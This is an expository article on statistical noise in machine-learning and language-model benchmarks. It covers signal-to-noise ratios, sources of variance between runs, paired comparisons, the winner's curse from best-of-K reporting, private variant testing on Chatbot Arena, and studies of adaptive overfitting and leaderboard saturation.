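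Giving both models the same questions helps but doesn't remove the problem. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on shared questions and found that on most benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is close to √(p(1 − p) / n), the standard error of one model's score. By that rule of thumb, the two leads are about 5 and 1.4 standard errors. The second is still below the usual threshold of 1.96.

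The table of spreads therefore exaggerates the effect of ceiling compression. If error rates fall tenfold and the methods' relative differences stay the same, the spread also falls tenfold. With fixed noise, r would rise a hundredfold, but the variance of the sampling noise also falls about tenfold, so r rises only about tenfold. If 94% of pairs are in the right order at the start, that share falls to 82%, compared with 65% under fixed noise.

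When methods converge well below the ceiling, sampling noise does not shrink. If the leading models all settle at around 35% on a hard examination, p(1 − p) stays the same, so the fixed-noise table applies in full. For a given fall in spread, a stagnating benchmark therefore loses its ability to rank methods faster than a saturating one.

### Signal and noise on real benchmarks

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether the ratio of spread to noise matters on real benchmarks. They looked at the problem of choosing training data for a large language model. A laboratory can't afford to train a large model on every candidate dataset, so it trains a small model on each and uses the dataset whose small model scores best. This works only if the small models rank the datasets in the same order as large ones would.

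From an earlier project called DataDecide, they took models with 25 different training datasets, at sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each benchmark, they calculated the share of dataset pairs that had the same order at a small size as at 1 billion. They call this share decision accuracy, and a coin toss would score 50%. They then compared it with two properties of the benchmark, measured on the small models:

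signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores near the end of training / its average score

To measure the noise, they scored several checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the end of a single training run. The model has nearly stopped learning by then, so changes in its score from one checkpoint to the next are mostly chance. This takes far less compute than retraining. To check whether it is a fair substitute, they trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these training runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit).

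The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither signal nor noise did so on its own. This fits the formulas, in which the chance of ranking a pair correctly depends on the spread divided by the noise. The ratio predicted decision accuracy almost equally well when Heineman and colleagues measured the spread by the standard deviation instead of the range.

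Two of their benchmarks, MMLU and a test of everyday reasoning called CommonsenseQA, have nearly the same signal for models of 300 million parameters, 0.054 and 0.056. But the noise is 0.004 on MMLU and 0.010 on CommonsenseQA. The ranking of models at 150 million parameters correctly predicts the order of 89% of pairs at 1 billion parameters on MMLU, and 69% on CommonsenseQA.

A correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation between benchmarks unexplained, and some benchmarks fit the pattern badly. The trivia test TriviaQA has one of the highest ratios, about 28 at 1 billion parameters, but small models get only 68% of its pairs right. On the science test ARC Challenge, the ratio is 6.6 and small models get 83% right. Noise can't be the whole reason, because decision accuracy also falls if a dataset that is really better for small models is really worse for large ones, and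 more careful measurement wouldn't prevent that.

These results compare different benchmarks, whereas the argument about saturation concerns a single benchmark as its competitors improve. Another part of the study comes closer to that. Heineman and colleagues calculated signal and noise for four groups of models, from about 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each group contained at least eight openly available models that had used similar amounts of computation, and the noise came from the last 30 checkpoints of one model of that size. Four benchmarks show the range of outcomes:

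| Benchmark | Signal, smallest to largest models | Noise, smallest to largest models | Ratio, smallest to largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 0.180 to 0.028 | 0.005 to 0.003 | 39.8 to 8.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 0.119 to 0.026 | 0.014 to 0.013 | 8.7 to 2.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.411 to 0.064 | 0.015 to 0.002 | 28.2 to 27.2 |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.568 to 0.409 | 0.250 to 0.040 | 2.3 to 10.2 |

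On SocialIQA, the signal shrank while the noise stayed nearly constant. On HellaSwag, the noise fell too, but by much less than the signal, which was the usual pattern across the 18 individual tests of knowledge and everyday reasoning. The signal fell on all 18, the noise fell on 17, and the signal-to-noise ratio fell on 17. TriviaQA's ratio hardly changed because its noise shrank almost as fast as its signal.

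The signal in these ratios is a range that includes luck, so the ratios can't be read as 1/r. The highest and lowest scores of eight equally good models would typically be about 2.8 noise standard deviations apart by chance. The ratio of 2.0 for SocialIQA is therefore no evidence that the largest models differ on it, and the ratios of around 3 that several benchmarks have at that size are hardly better. The evidence is probably weaker still, because every checkpoint answers the same questions and the noise figure leaves out the luck of which questions are on the test. The groups also contain different models from different developers, so some of the change from one size to the next may come from which models were available.

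On six of the seven mathematics tests, the signal-to-noise ratio rose with model size. Small models fail most of these problems, and their few successes depend heavily on chance. On Minerva MATH, the noise was less than a sixth as large for the larger models as for the small ones, while the signal was little more than a quarter lower. The test was therefore one of the more informative ones for the larger models, although it had been too hard to rank the small ones.

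## Where the noise comes from and how large it is

The previous section's tables used an invented figure of 1 point for the noise. On real benchmarks the standard deviation ranges from a few hundredths of a point to more than 5 points, depending on the model, the test and which sources of variation a researcher counts. More runs reduce the noise from some sources, more test items reduce it from others, and neither reduces the rest.

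Before the current generation of language models, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared many of these sources on five tasks, including sorting CIFAR-10 images and judging the sentiment of short texts. For each source, they retrained the model 200 times, changing only that source's random choices.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that redrawing the data caused the most variance in scores. Changing either the initial weights or the order of the training examples generally caused less than half as much. They also repeated the search for hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that researchers choose by trial. Scores from independent searches, each with up to 200 trials, varied about as much as scores from different initial weights.

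The average improvement in published records was about twice the total noise in a single score, measured as a standard deviation. The difference between two single scores is noisier by a factor of √2, so the average improvement was only about 1.4 times the noise in the comparison.

### Noise that averages out over runs

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how initial weights and data order affect the loss of a language model with 300 million parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Across five runs per condition, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add up and the last figure would be 0.0105. This is likely because training amplifies small differences, so either change alone causes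 nearly as much variation as both together.

Five runs give only a rough estimate, however, and *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, by Thomas, reports a different pattern in a model half that size. With three runs per condition, the standard deviation was 0.012 for initial weights, 0.009 for randomness during training and 0.015 for both, about what adding the two variances predicts. One possible improvement Thomas had tested, gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each training update), had lowered the loss by 0.014. Changing only the seed of the original model lowered it by 0.018 in one run and 0.038 in another.

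Measured in points of accuracy, the effect of the seed varies widely:

- *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.56 points for models of 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters. The score was an average over a suite of tests, which is steadier than a single test because good luck on one partly offsets bad luck on another.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found large differences on individual tests, even when only the initial weights varied. HellaSwag was one of the more stable tests.
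- van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied fifty training runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Most were highly consistent, but a few were outliers. Someone with three runs will usually miss a rare failure like this, or else catch one and overestimate the ordinary noise.

A language model first learns from a large body of text (pretraining) and then from a smaller, more specialised set of examples (fine-tuning). Researchers often repeat only the fine-tuning because it is much cheaper. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised, so repeating only the fine-tuning would have missed most of the noise. A seed's original score did not predict the results when its initial weights were combined with other seeds'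 data orders, so researchers could not have found a lucky set of initial weights and reused it.

The choice of checkpoint matters less. Heineman and colleagues found that ARC Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. If the scores vary independently around a stable average, their standard deviation is about 0.4 points. Averaging several late checkpoints reduces this noise without further training.

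Models usually pick each word of an answer at random from the likely continuations, and this random decoding can matter much more. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on sets of competition mathematics problems. Two of the sets, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points on the first and 2.5 on the second.

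They give standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure is probably the range between the highest and lowest scores, because independent answers to 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In their later results, with ten runs per model, most standard deviations on AIME'24 are between 3 and 7 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, most are below 2.

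In practice, noise remains even when an evaluator sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, to zero so that the model always picks the most likely word. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarises their analysis, supposedly identical attempts diverge within the first few percent of the text. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36, exactly as Lehr's rule gives for a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Those runs would establish a gain only on these 500 tasks, not on other tasks of the same kind.

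### Noise that only more test items reduce

In Bouthillier and colleagues' classification tasks, the variation from redrawing the data was close to the sampling noise predicted by the formula √(p(1 − p) / n). This suggests that most of the variation came from the limited size of the test set.

Tests of coding agents are small because every task takes a long time to run. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three tests with 132, 66 and 124 tasks, and each agent gets three attempts per task. On the 66-task test, an agent that solves half the tasks on average, with its chances of solving individual tasks spread evenly between 0 and 1, would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. Unlimited attempts would lower this only to 3.6. If all three tests counted only passes and failures, the average of the three scores would still have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

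### Errors that repetition leaves in place

An evaluator also has to choose a prompt, a computer and a time limit, and usually keeps them the same in every run. Suppose one run has variance V, and runs that share such a choice have scores that correlate at ρ. Bouthillier and colleagues show that the average of k runs then has variance

V × (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k).

As the number of runs k grows, the variance of their mean approaches ρV instead of zero, where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. With ρ = 0.5, any number of runs is worth at most two independent ones. In the experiments, the common practice of varying only the initial weights also did no better than two independent runs. Varying every source of noise except the hyperparameters made 100 runs worth between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task, and took no more compute. If the evaluator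 deliberately varies a choice instead of fixing it, its effect therefore becomes noise that averages out.

The computing set-up alone can change a score by several points. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer's command line, differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. The Terminal-Bench team has since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the time, processors and memory for each task, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and one model's score on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points. Changing the test software usually changed scores by 1 or 2 points.

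Changing a prompt may change a model's answers without changing its score. When *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) relabelled the answer options on 50 questions, GPT-4o still answered 39 correctly, but five right answers became wrong and five wrong answers became right. Some of these changes may have been ordinary randomness, since the paper did not repeat the test with the original labels to check.

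In many evaluations, a second language model grades the answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculated how much the results depend on the prompt's wording and the choice of grader. In two applications, standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. Adding more items makes the underestimate worse, because the reported standard error shrinks while the result still depends on one prompt and one grader.

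Wrong labels are also the same in every run. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) found errors in 5.1% of 4,308 answers from English test sets, using language models to verify the corrections. The rate ranged from 0.1% in a set of reasoning problems to 13.4% in Web Questions, where some answers were out of date or the key left out acceptable alternatives. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, points out that benchmark makers often build on older benchmarks and copy their errors.

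Suppose the answer key for a test of 1,000 questions has 20 errors. If one model happens to give the key's wrong answer 12 times and another does so 4 times, the first gains 0.8 points on the second by being wrong more often. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, a paper on choosing the right meaning of a word in context, warns that such errors start to decide the ranking once the leading systems are within a point of each other. When the researchers corrected 211 labels in their benchmark, GPT-5.5 gained 190 right answers and lost 5. Part of that gain may come from how they found the errors, since a panel of models had chosen which labels humans should check.

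Wrong labels do less damage to the ranking when the models' scores are spread widely. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 vision models on difficult photographs. Accepting correct labels that the answer key had missed raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. The rankings before and after correction had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, so about 95% of pairs kept their order. Models with close scores are the most likely to switch places.

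### Errors that remain in a perfect measurement

Even with a correct answer key and unlimited runs, a benchmark can measure something other than what its users care about. As the first section described, maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench Verified repairs that passed the automatic tests. In that March 2026 study, METR had four maintainers from three software projects review 296 repairs by five models, without telling them whether a human or an AI had written the code.

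Maintainers' judgments are noisy too. They accepted only 68% of human-written repairs that the projects had already merged, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score. On that scale, the agents' success rate was still 24.2 points higher when measured by the automatic tests than by the maintainers' judgments, with a standard error of 2.7 points. More runs and more tasks would make both rates more precise but wouldn't eliminate the gap between them.

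Some rejected repairs didn't fix the fault or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, so a ranking by automatic tests may flatter it. The sample covers only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. (Audits of SWE-bench have found further faults in the tests themselves.)

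### Why an error bar can be too small

When language-model results are published with error bars, the bars usually cover only the sampling of test items. They leave out variation between training runs, which can be large. While fine-tuning models to reason in Greek for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks interpreting differences of a few points between training recipes. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

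The scores span 7.7 points and have a standard deviation of 4.4. The usual error bar for a test of that size was ±3.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that training variance was "roughly twice as large" as sampling error. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, as is customary, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and training noise is about two and a half times as large. Sampling error and training noise together give a 95% margin of about ±9 points.

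This estimate depends heavily on the one bad run, since the other two differ by only 0.2 points. In the bad run, the model's score on logic questions fell from about 55 to 36, and it failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that training may occasionally fail outright, in which case a standard deviation describes the noise poorly. But a researcher who trains each method once can't tell whether any of those runs failed this way. They calculate that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method.

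The usual error bar is too small on some benchmarks but not on others. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the models showed statistically significant differences more often than the luck of the test items would explain, but on HellaSwag they did so less often.

### Paired comparison

All this noise might suggest that close scores never mean anything. But two methods that take the same test share much of their luck, and shared luck cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

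Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

When two models tend to miss the same questions, the covariance between their scores is large, and the difference between the scores can be less noisy than either score.

Suppose model A answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 915. The scores alone don't show on how many questions the models disagree. Two possibilities are:

| | Similar models | Unrelated models |
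|---|---|---|
| Both right | 890 | 825 |
| Only A right | 10 | 75 |
| Only B right | 25 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 75 | 10 |
| B's lead | 15 | 15 |
| Typical chance variation in the lead | 5.9 | 12.8 |
| Lead divided by chance variation | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The lead depends only on the questions where one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the lead would typically vary by the square root of the number of disagreements. The similar models disagree on 35 questions, and B wins 25 of them, for a lead of 15. Equally good models would split at least that unevenly only about 1.7% of the time. The unrelated models disagree on 165 questions, so the same lead of 15 could easily be luck.

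A 1.5-point lead can therefore be good evidence or hardly any, and readers can't tell which from a leaderboard that shows only scores. By Wang's rule of thumb, a typical pair of language models at this level would disagree on about 90 questions. The lead would then be 1.6 times its chance variation, which is too small to be statistically significant. Pairing helps most when one model is a slightly modified version of the other, as in much incremental research.

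Pairing works even better when the evaluator also averages out the randomness in the models' answers. Wang gives figures for two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. If each model answered a different set of problems, their scores would have to differ by 11 points to be significant. The threshold falls to 8 points if they answer the same problems, and to 2 to 4 points if the evaluator also averages each model's answers over many attempts. In another example, two versions of a coding agent started from the same checkpoint. One led the other by 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison, and by 3.5 after averaging over five checkpoints.

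These comparisons show that one trained model is better than another on questions of this kind, but not that the method behind it is better, because a lucky seed may have produced the better model. To test the method, researchers can also pair by seed, training both methods with each seed and looking at the difference in score. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the standard method scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds, and the new method gained 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points over it, so the gain varied less than the scores did.

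Two methods can still differ by chance when they share a seed, though. Thomas notes that adding parameters to a model changes the order in which the program draws its random numbers, which changes the initial weights.

Using very few seeds also limits what a test can show. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, compared small modifications of image and text classifiers using three paired seeds and a test that randomly flips the signs of the differences. The test never found a significant gain, and Du recommends this caution as a safe default. But three differences have only eight possible sign patterns, and two of them, all positive and all negative, are equally extreme, so the p-value can't fall below 2/8, or 0.25, however large the gain. Reaching the 5% level takes at least six seeds, and with exactly six, the same method must be ahead on every one.

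## What happens when the best of many scores is reported

Measurement noise is as likely to raise a method's score as to lower it, but the methods whose scores it raises are more likely to reach the top of a leaderboard. If twenty teams each measure their own method once and honestly report the result, the highest of the twenty scores will usually be too high, an effect called the winner's curse.

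### How large the overstatement is

Suppose K methods compete, and true performance T and measurement noise E follow independent bell curves. On average, the highest score is m standard deviations above the average score, where m is the expected maximum of K draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Skill and luck contribute to that lead in proportion to their variances:

winner's expected true lead over the average = m · Var(T) / √(Var(T) + Var(E))

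expected overstatement = m · Var(E) / √(Var(T) + Var(E))

For twenty methods, m is about 1.87. With 1 point of noise and a spread of 2 points, the winner is truly 3.3 points above average, and its score overstates its performance by 0.8 points. If the spread falls to half a point and the noise stays the same, the winner is only 0.4 points above average, and the overstatement grows to 1.7 points. Noise then accounts for four fifths of the winner's apparent lead.

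If we know the spread and the noise, the winner's score needs no correction beyond the usual one for regression to the mean. For citations, You and colleagues prove that their result holds for the most cited paper just as it does for any other paper with the same score. Having more competitors matters only because it raises the top score.

The winner's curse also makes it harder for the next good method to gain recognition. With an average of 90, a spread of half a point and 1 point of noise, the best of twenty scores is about 92.1, although the method that produced it truly performs at about 90.4. A new method that truly performs at 91, an improvement larger than the half-point spread, would beat that record only about 14% of the time if measured once, but 52% of the time if its inventor reported the best of five measurements.

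In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score is overstated on 14 language-model benchmarks by re-ranking the models on random samples of each benchmark's tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 173 models and 500 tasks, they drew 268 tasks at random with replacement, found the model that scored highest on them, and subtracted its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. They averaged this difference over 5,000 samples, then scaled the average down to get their estimate, because the samples are smaller than the full benchmark.

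Two models tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked the leader using half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

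The figure for SWE-bench Verified is only half the standard error of a single score, which is about 1.8 points at that level. This is partly because the models all attempt the same tasks, so their scores have much of their random error in common.

During 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those gains were smaller than the estimated amount by which luck inflates a record score. They may still be real, since luck had probably inflated the earlier records too.

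### Trying many times

Xu and colleagues' estimate covers selection among the entries on a leaderboard. It can't include attempts that a team made and never published. One team can produce a winner's curse alone by training the same method with several seeds and reporting the best run. All the runs have the same true performance, so the whole gain is luck. With 1 point of noise, it grows as follows:

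| Runs | Expected overstatement of the best run (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Suppose a researcher compares the best of ten runs of a new method with a single run of an old method that is equally good. Each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method will appear to win ten times out of eleven.

If every team reported the best of ten runs, all the scores would be about 1.5 points too high, but the ranking would be more reliable than with single runs. The best of ten varies by about 0.59 points, while a single score varies by 1 point. The average of ten runs is better still, because it varies by 0.32 points and has no bias. The ranking becomes less reliable when some teams choose from many more runs than others. A team that reports the best of 100 runs gains about 1 point over a team that reports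 the best of ten, which is twice the spread on our crowded leaderboard.

You et al. argue that best-of-K search also increases the variance of proxy error, and with it the noise-to-signal ratio r. In their example, which they call stylised, gains from individual attempts follow a Pareto distribution, where most gains are small and a few are very large. The typical best gain then grows roughly as K^(1/α), where a smaller α means that very large gains are more common. With α = 3, making ten times as many attempts about doubles the typical best gain. The conclusion depends on those rare large gains. If the noise instead follows a bell curve and all teams search equally, the variance of the best score falls as K rises.

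Tuning on the test set produces some real improvement, because some settings are better than others, but luck also raises the best score. If a researcher tries twenty settings whose true performance has a spread of half a point, the best-scoring setting is truly 0.4 points better than average but appears 2.1 points better, as with the twenty competing methods. A researcher who chooses the setting on a separate validation set of the same size, and then scores it once on the test set, gets the real 0.4-point improvement without the bias.

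Whether picking a seed is legitimate depends on the claim. A company that trains ten models and releases the one that does best on validation data may well be releasing a better model. But if a paper reports that model's score as typical of its training method, it misleads anyone who trains with a new seed.

### Reporting only the favourable datasets

Researchers can also choose which datasets to report. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of datasets for classifying sequences of measurements, demonstrates this with a deliberately useless method that deletes the first quarter of every sequence and then compares sequences in the standard way. It beat the standard method on all twenty datasets that its inventors chose to report, but was no improvement on the full archive.

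The UCR archive once had 85 datasets. A new method that is no better than its rival overall might still win on about half of them, leaving some 40 favourable datasets to choose from. *The UCR Time Series Archive* cites a paper that used 48 of the 85 and points out that an outsider can't tell whether that paper's authors chose them before or after seeing the results.

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) defines cherry-picking as "deliberate or random", so it includes researchers who test on a few datasets to save computing time and happen to pick ones that suit their method. It found that the choice of datasets can seriously distort a model's apparent performance, even when researchers report results on more datasets.

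### Testing private variants before release

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from these votes. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the version they released. By its count, Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

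Singh and colleagues disagree with the site's operators about how much this helps. They simulated the best score among several variants, and give the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The operators, now called Arena, replied that the result depended entirely on how much variation in scores the researchers had assumed. In the operators' own simulation, a company that tested 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each gained only about 11 points. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that Singh and colleagues had mixed up two effects of private testing. One is the luck in the winning score, which is a bias. The other is that private testing helps a company find its best variant if the variants really differ, which the operators consider part of a benchmark's job.

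The operators are right to separate these effects, which are the two terms of the winner's curse formula. But even the real gain can make a comparison between companies unfair, because a company that picks the best of 27 variants will tend to rank above an equally capable company that submits one.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the live site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the error margins overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Arena is right about the noise, since the gap is about 1.1 times its standard error if these are the usual 95% margins. But this noise was enough to move a model past four competitors, and a company that can withdraw the lower score will benefit from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about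 2.2 standard errors, so these versions probably differed in quality.

Votes cast after a model's release correct the lucky part of its score, because they didn't affect which variant the company chose. If the site pools old and new votes, 3,000 fresh votes will roughly halve an overstatement from the first 3,000. As of April 2026, companies can still test several variants under the site's rules, but the site marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough fresh votes (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*).

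Private variants of one model usually resemble each other, so a company gains less from luck by picking the best of them than it would if they were independent. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead must be to remain statistically significant after such a search. In their examples, 27 similar variants raise the required lead only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

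However, models can agree on most questions and still have average scores that are much less correlated. Yang and Chen examined five variants of one small language model on a leaderboard score that averages MMLU with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The variants' right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.90 over all questions, but their average scores had a correlation of only 0.46. GSM8K has less than a tenth as many questions as MMLU but counts equally in the average, so it caused 91% of the chance variation, and the variants agreed much less on it.

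A lucky score falls when someone repeats the measurement, whether or not the company chose it on purpose, but fresh votes don't correct deliberate gaming. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that the Llama 4 model on their leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Such a model may keep winning votes for as long as people vote, so its score can accurately measure its true performance on the benchmark, but users learn little from it about the version they can download.

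### Why reusing a test set should spoil it

The analysis so far applies to attempts that don't depend on the results of earlier ones. Researchers who use the same test set for years also learn from its scores, and in principle this does much more damage.

Suppose a test has 10,000 true-or-false questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 51.6%. The contestant can do better by using all the scores. They can reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then answer each question by majority vote among all 1,000 sets. The combined answers will score about 60% on this test, but the contestant's expected score on new questions is still 50%.

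Researchers also select by score, in a milder way, when they build on whatever raised the score in earlier papers. Some of those changes helped only on the particular test questions, and their effects could add up over the years. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

This has happened in competitions on the website Kaggle, where a public leaderboard shows scores on one part of the test set during the contest and the organisers use a hidden part to decide the winner. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth on the hidden data.

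### What happened when researchers checked

Large effects of this kind seem to be rare. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after almost a decade of heavy use. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. They tested models from the whole period on both the old and new images.

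Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If overfitting had caused the drop, it should have affected the later models most, because their designers had more previous results to learn from. Instead, each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the models stayed in nearly the same order.

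Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They could change average accuracy on ImageNet by about 14 points just by choosing images that more or fewer human labellers had recognised as belonging to the class. They note that their design can't detect overfitting that lowered every model's new score by about the same amount, so this could still have happened.

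The figure of 1.7 is partly due to scores being compressed near the 100% ceiling on the easier original test. A model of the kind used before deep networks scored 85.6% on the original images. In logits, the best CIFAR-10 model led it by about 2.3 on those images and 2.1 on the new ones, so its lead carried over almost in full but didn't grow.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder images by using 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Most of these competitions had split their test items at random into a public set and a hidden set, so a higher score on the public set than on the hidden set would be a sign of overfitting.

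In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and hidden scores was mostly within 2 points and about as often negative as positive. The five competitions with larger differences had very small test sets or, in one case, a split that wasn't random. Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions, one of which received more than 35,000 submissions. In two of the four, public and hidden scores differed systematically by about 1 point, but only one of these differences was in the direction overfitting would cause.

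One possible reason the effects are small is that researchers mostly build on results that beat the record, and so make little use of the information in other scores. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, turns this habit into a leaderboard rule by showing a new score only if it clearly improves on the team's previous best. When they applied the rule to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues suggest another reason, that the models people actually train are too similar to exploit many quirks of a test set.

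Neither study settles the order of nearly equal methods. The models ranked first and fourth on the original ImageNet test scored 82.9% and 82.5%. On the new images they ranked third and first, but both scored 72.2% after rounding, with an error margin of about 0.9 points. The new test was too small to show which of them was better. Roelofs and colleagues left out changes in rank because noise can reorder a crowded leaderboard even when nobody has overfitted.

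An effect can also be too small for these studies to detect and still decide which model ranks first. ImageNet's original test has 50,000 images, so a model that gets 83% right has a standard error of about 0.17 points. The best score among 1,000 equally good and independent models would be about 0.5 points too high. That error is too small to see among models whose scores range from 21% to 83%, but it is larger than the gap between first and fourth place.

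## What leaderboards show about the order at the top

Nobody knows the true performance of the methods on a real leaderboard, so researchers can't count how many are ranked wrongly. They can check whether the leaders' scores are further apart than chance alone would explain, and whether a lead remains when the test changes or the comparison is made fairer.

### How close the leaders are

Akhtar and colleagues measured how crowded the top places are on 60 text-based language-model benchmarks. Most came from the evaluation reports of large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and each needed a reasonably current leaderboard. For every benchmark they took the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, written as fractions, and calculated

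R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

saturation index = exp(−R²),

where m stands for the number of questions. The denominator is the standard error of the gap between two models that take separate tests. If the five leaders tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap equal to its standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap twice as large gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high saturation and at least 0.9 very high. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

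Akhtar and colleagues use √n for m, although the obvious value is n, the actual number of questions. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with m = n the largest ones would have such small standard errors that they would almost never count as saturated. The square root makes the error bars much wider, because it treats MATH500 as a test of 22 questions and would treat a test with MMLU's 14,042 questions as one of 118.

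Akhtar and colleagues give worked figures for five benchmarks. The last two columns of this table recalculate them with n:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with n | Gap in standard errors, with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly renewed) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
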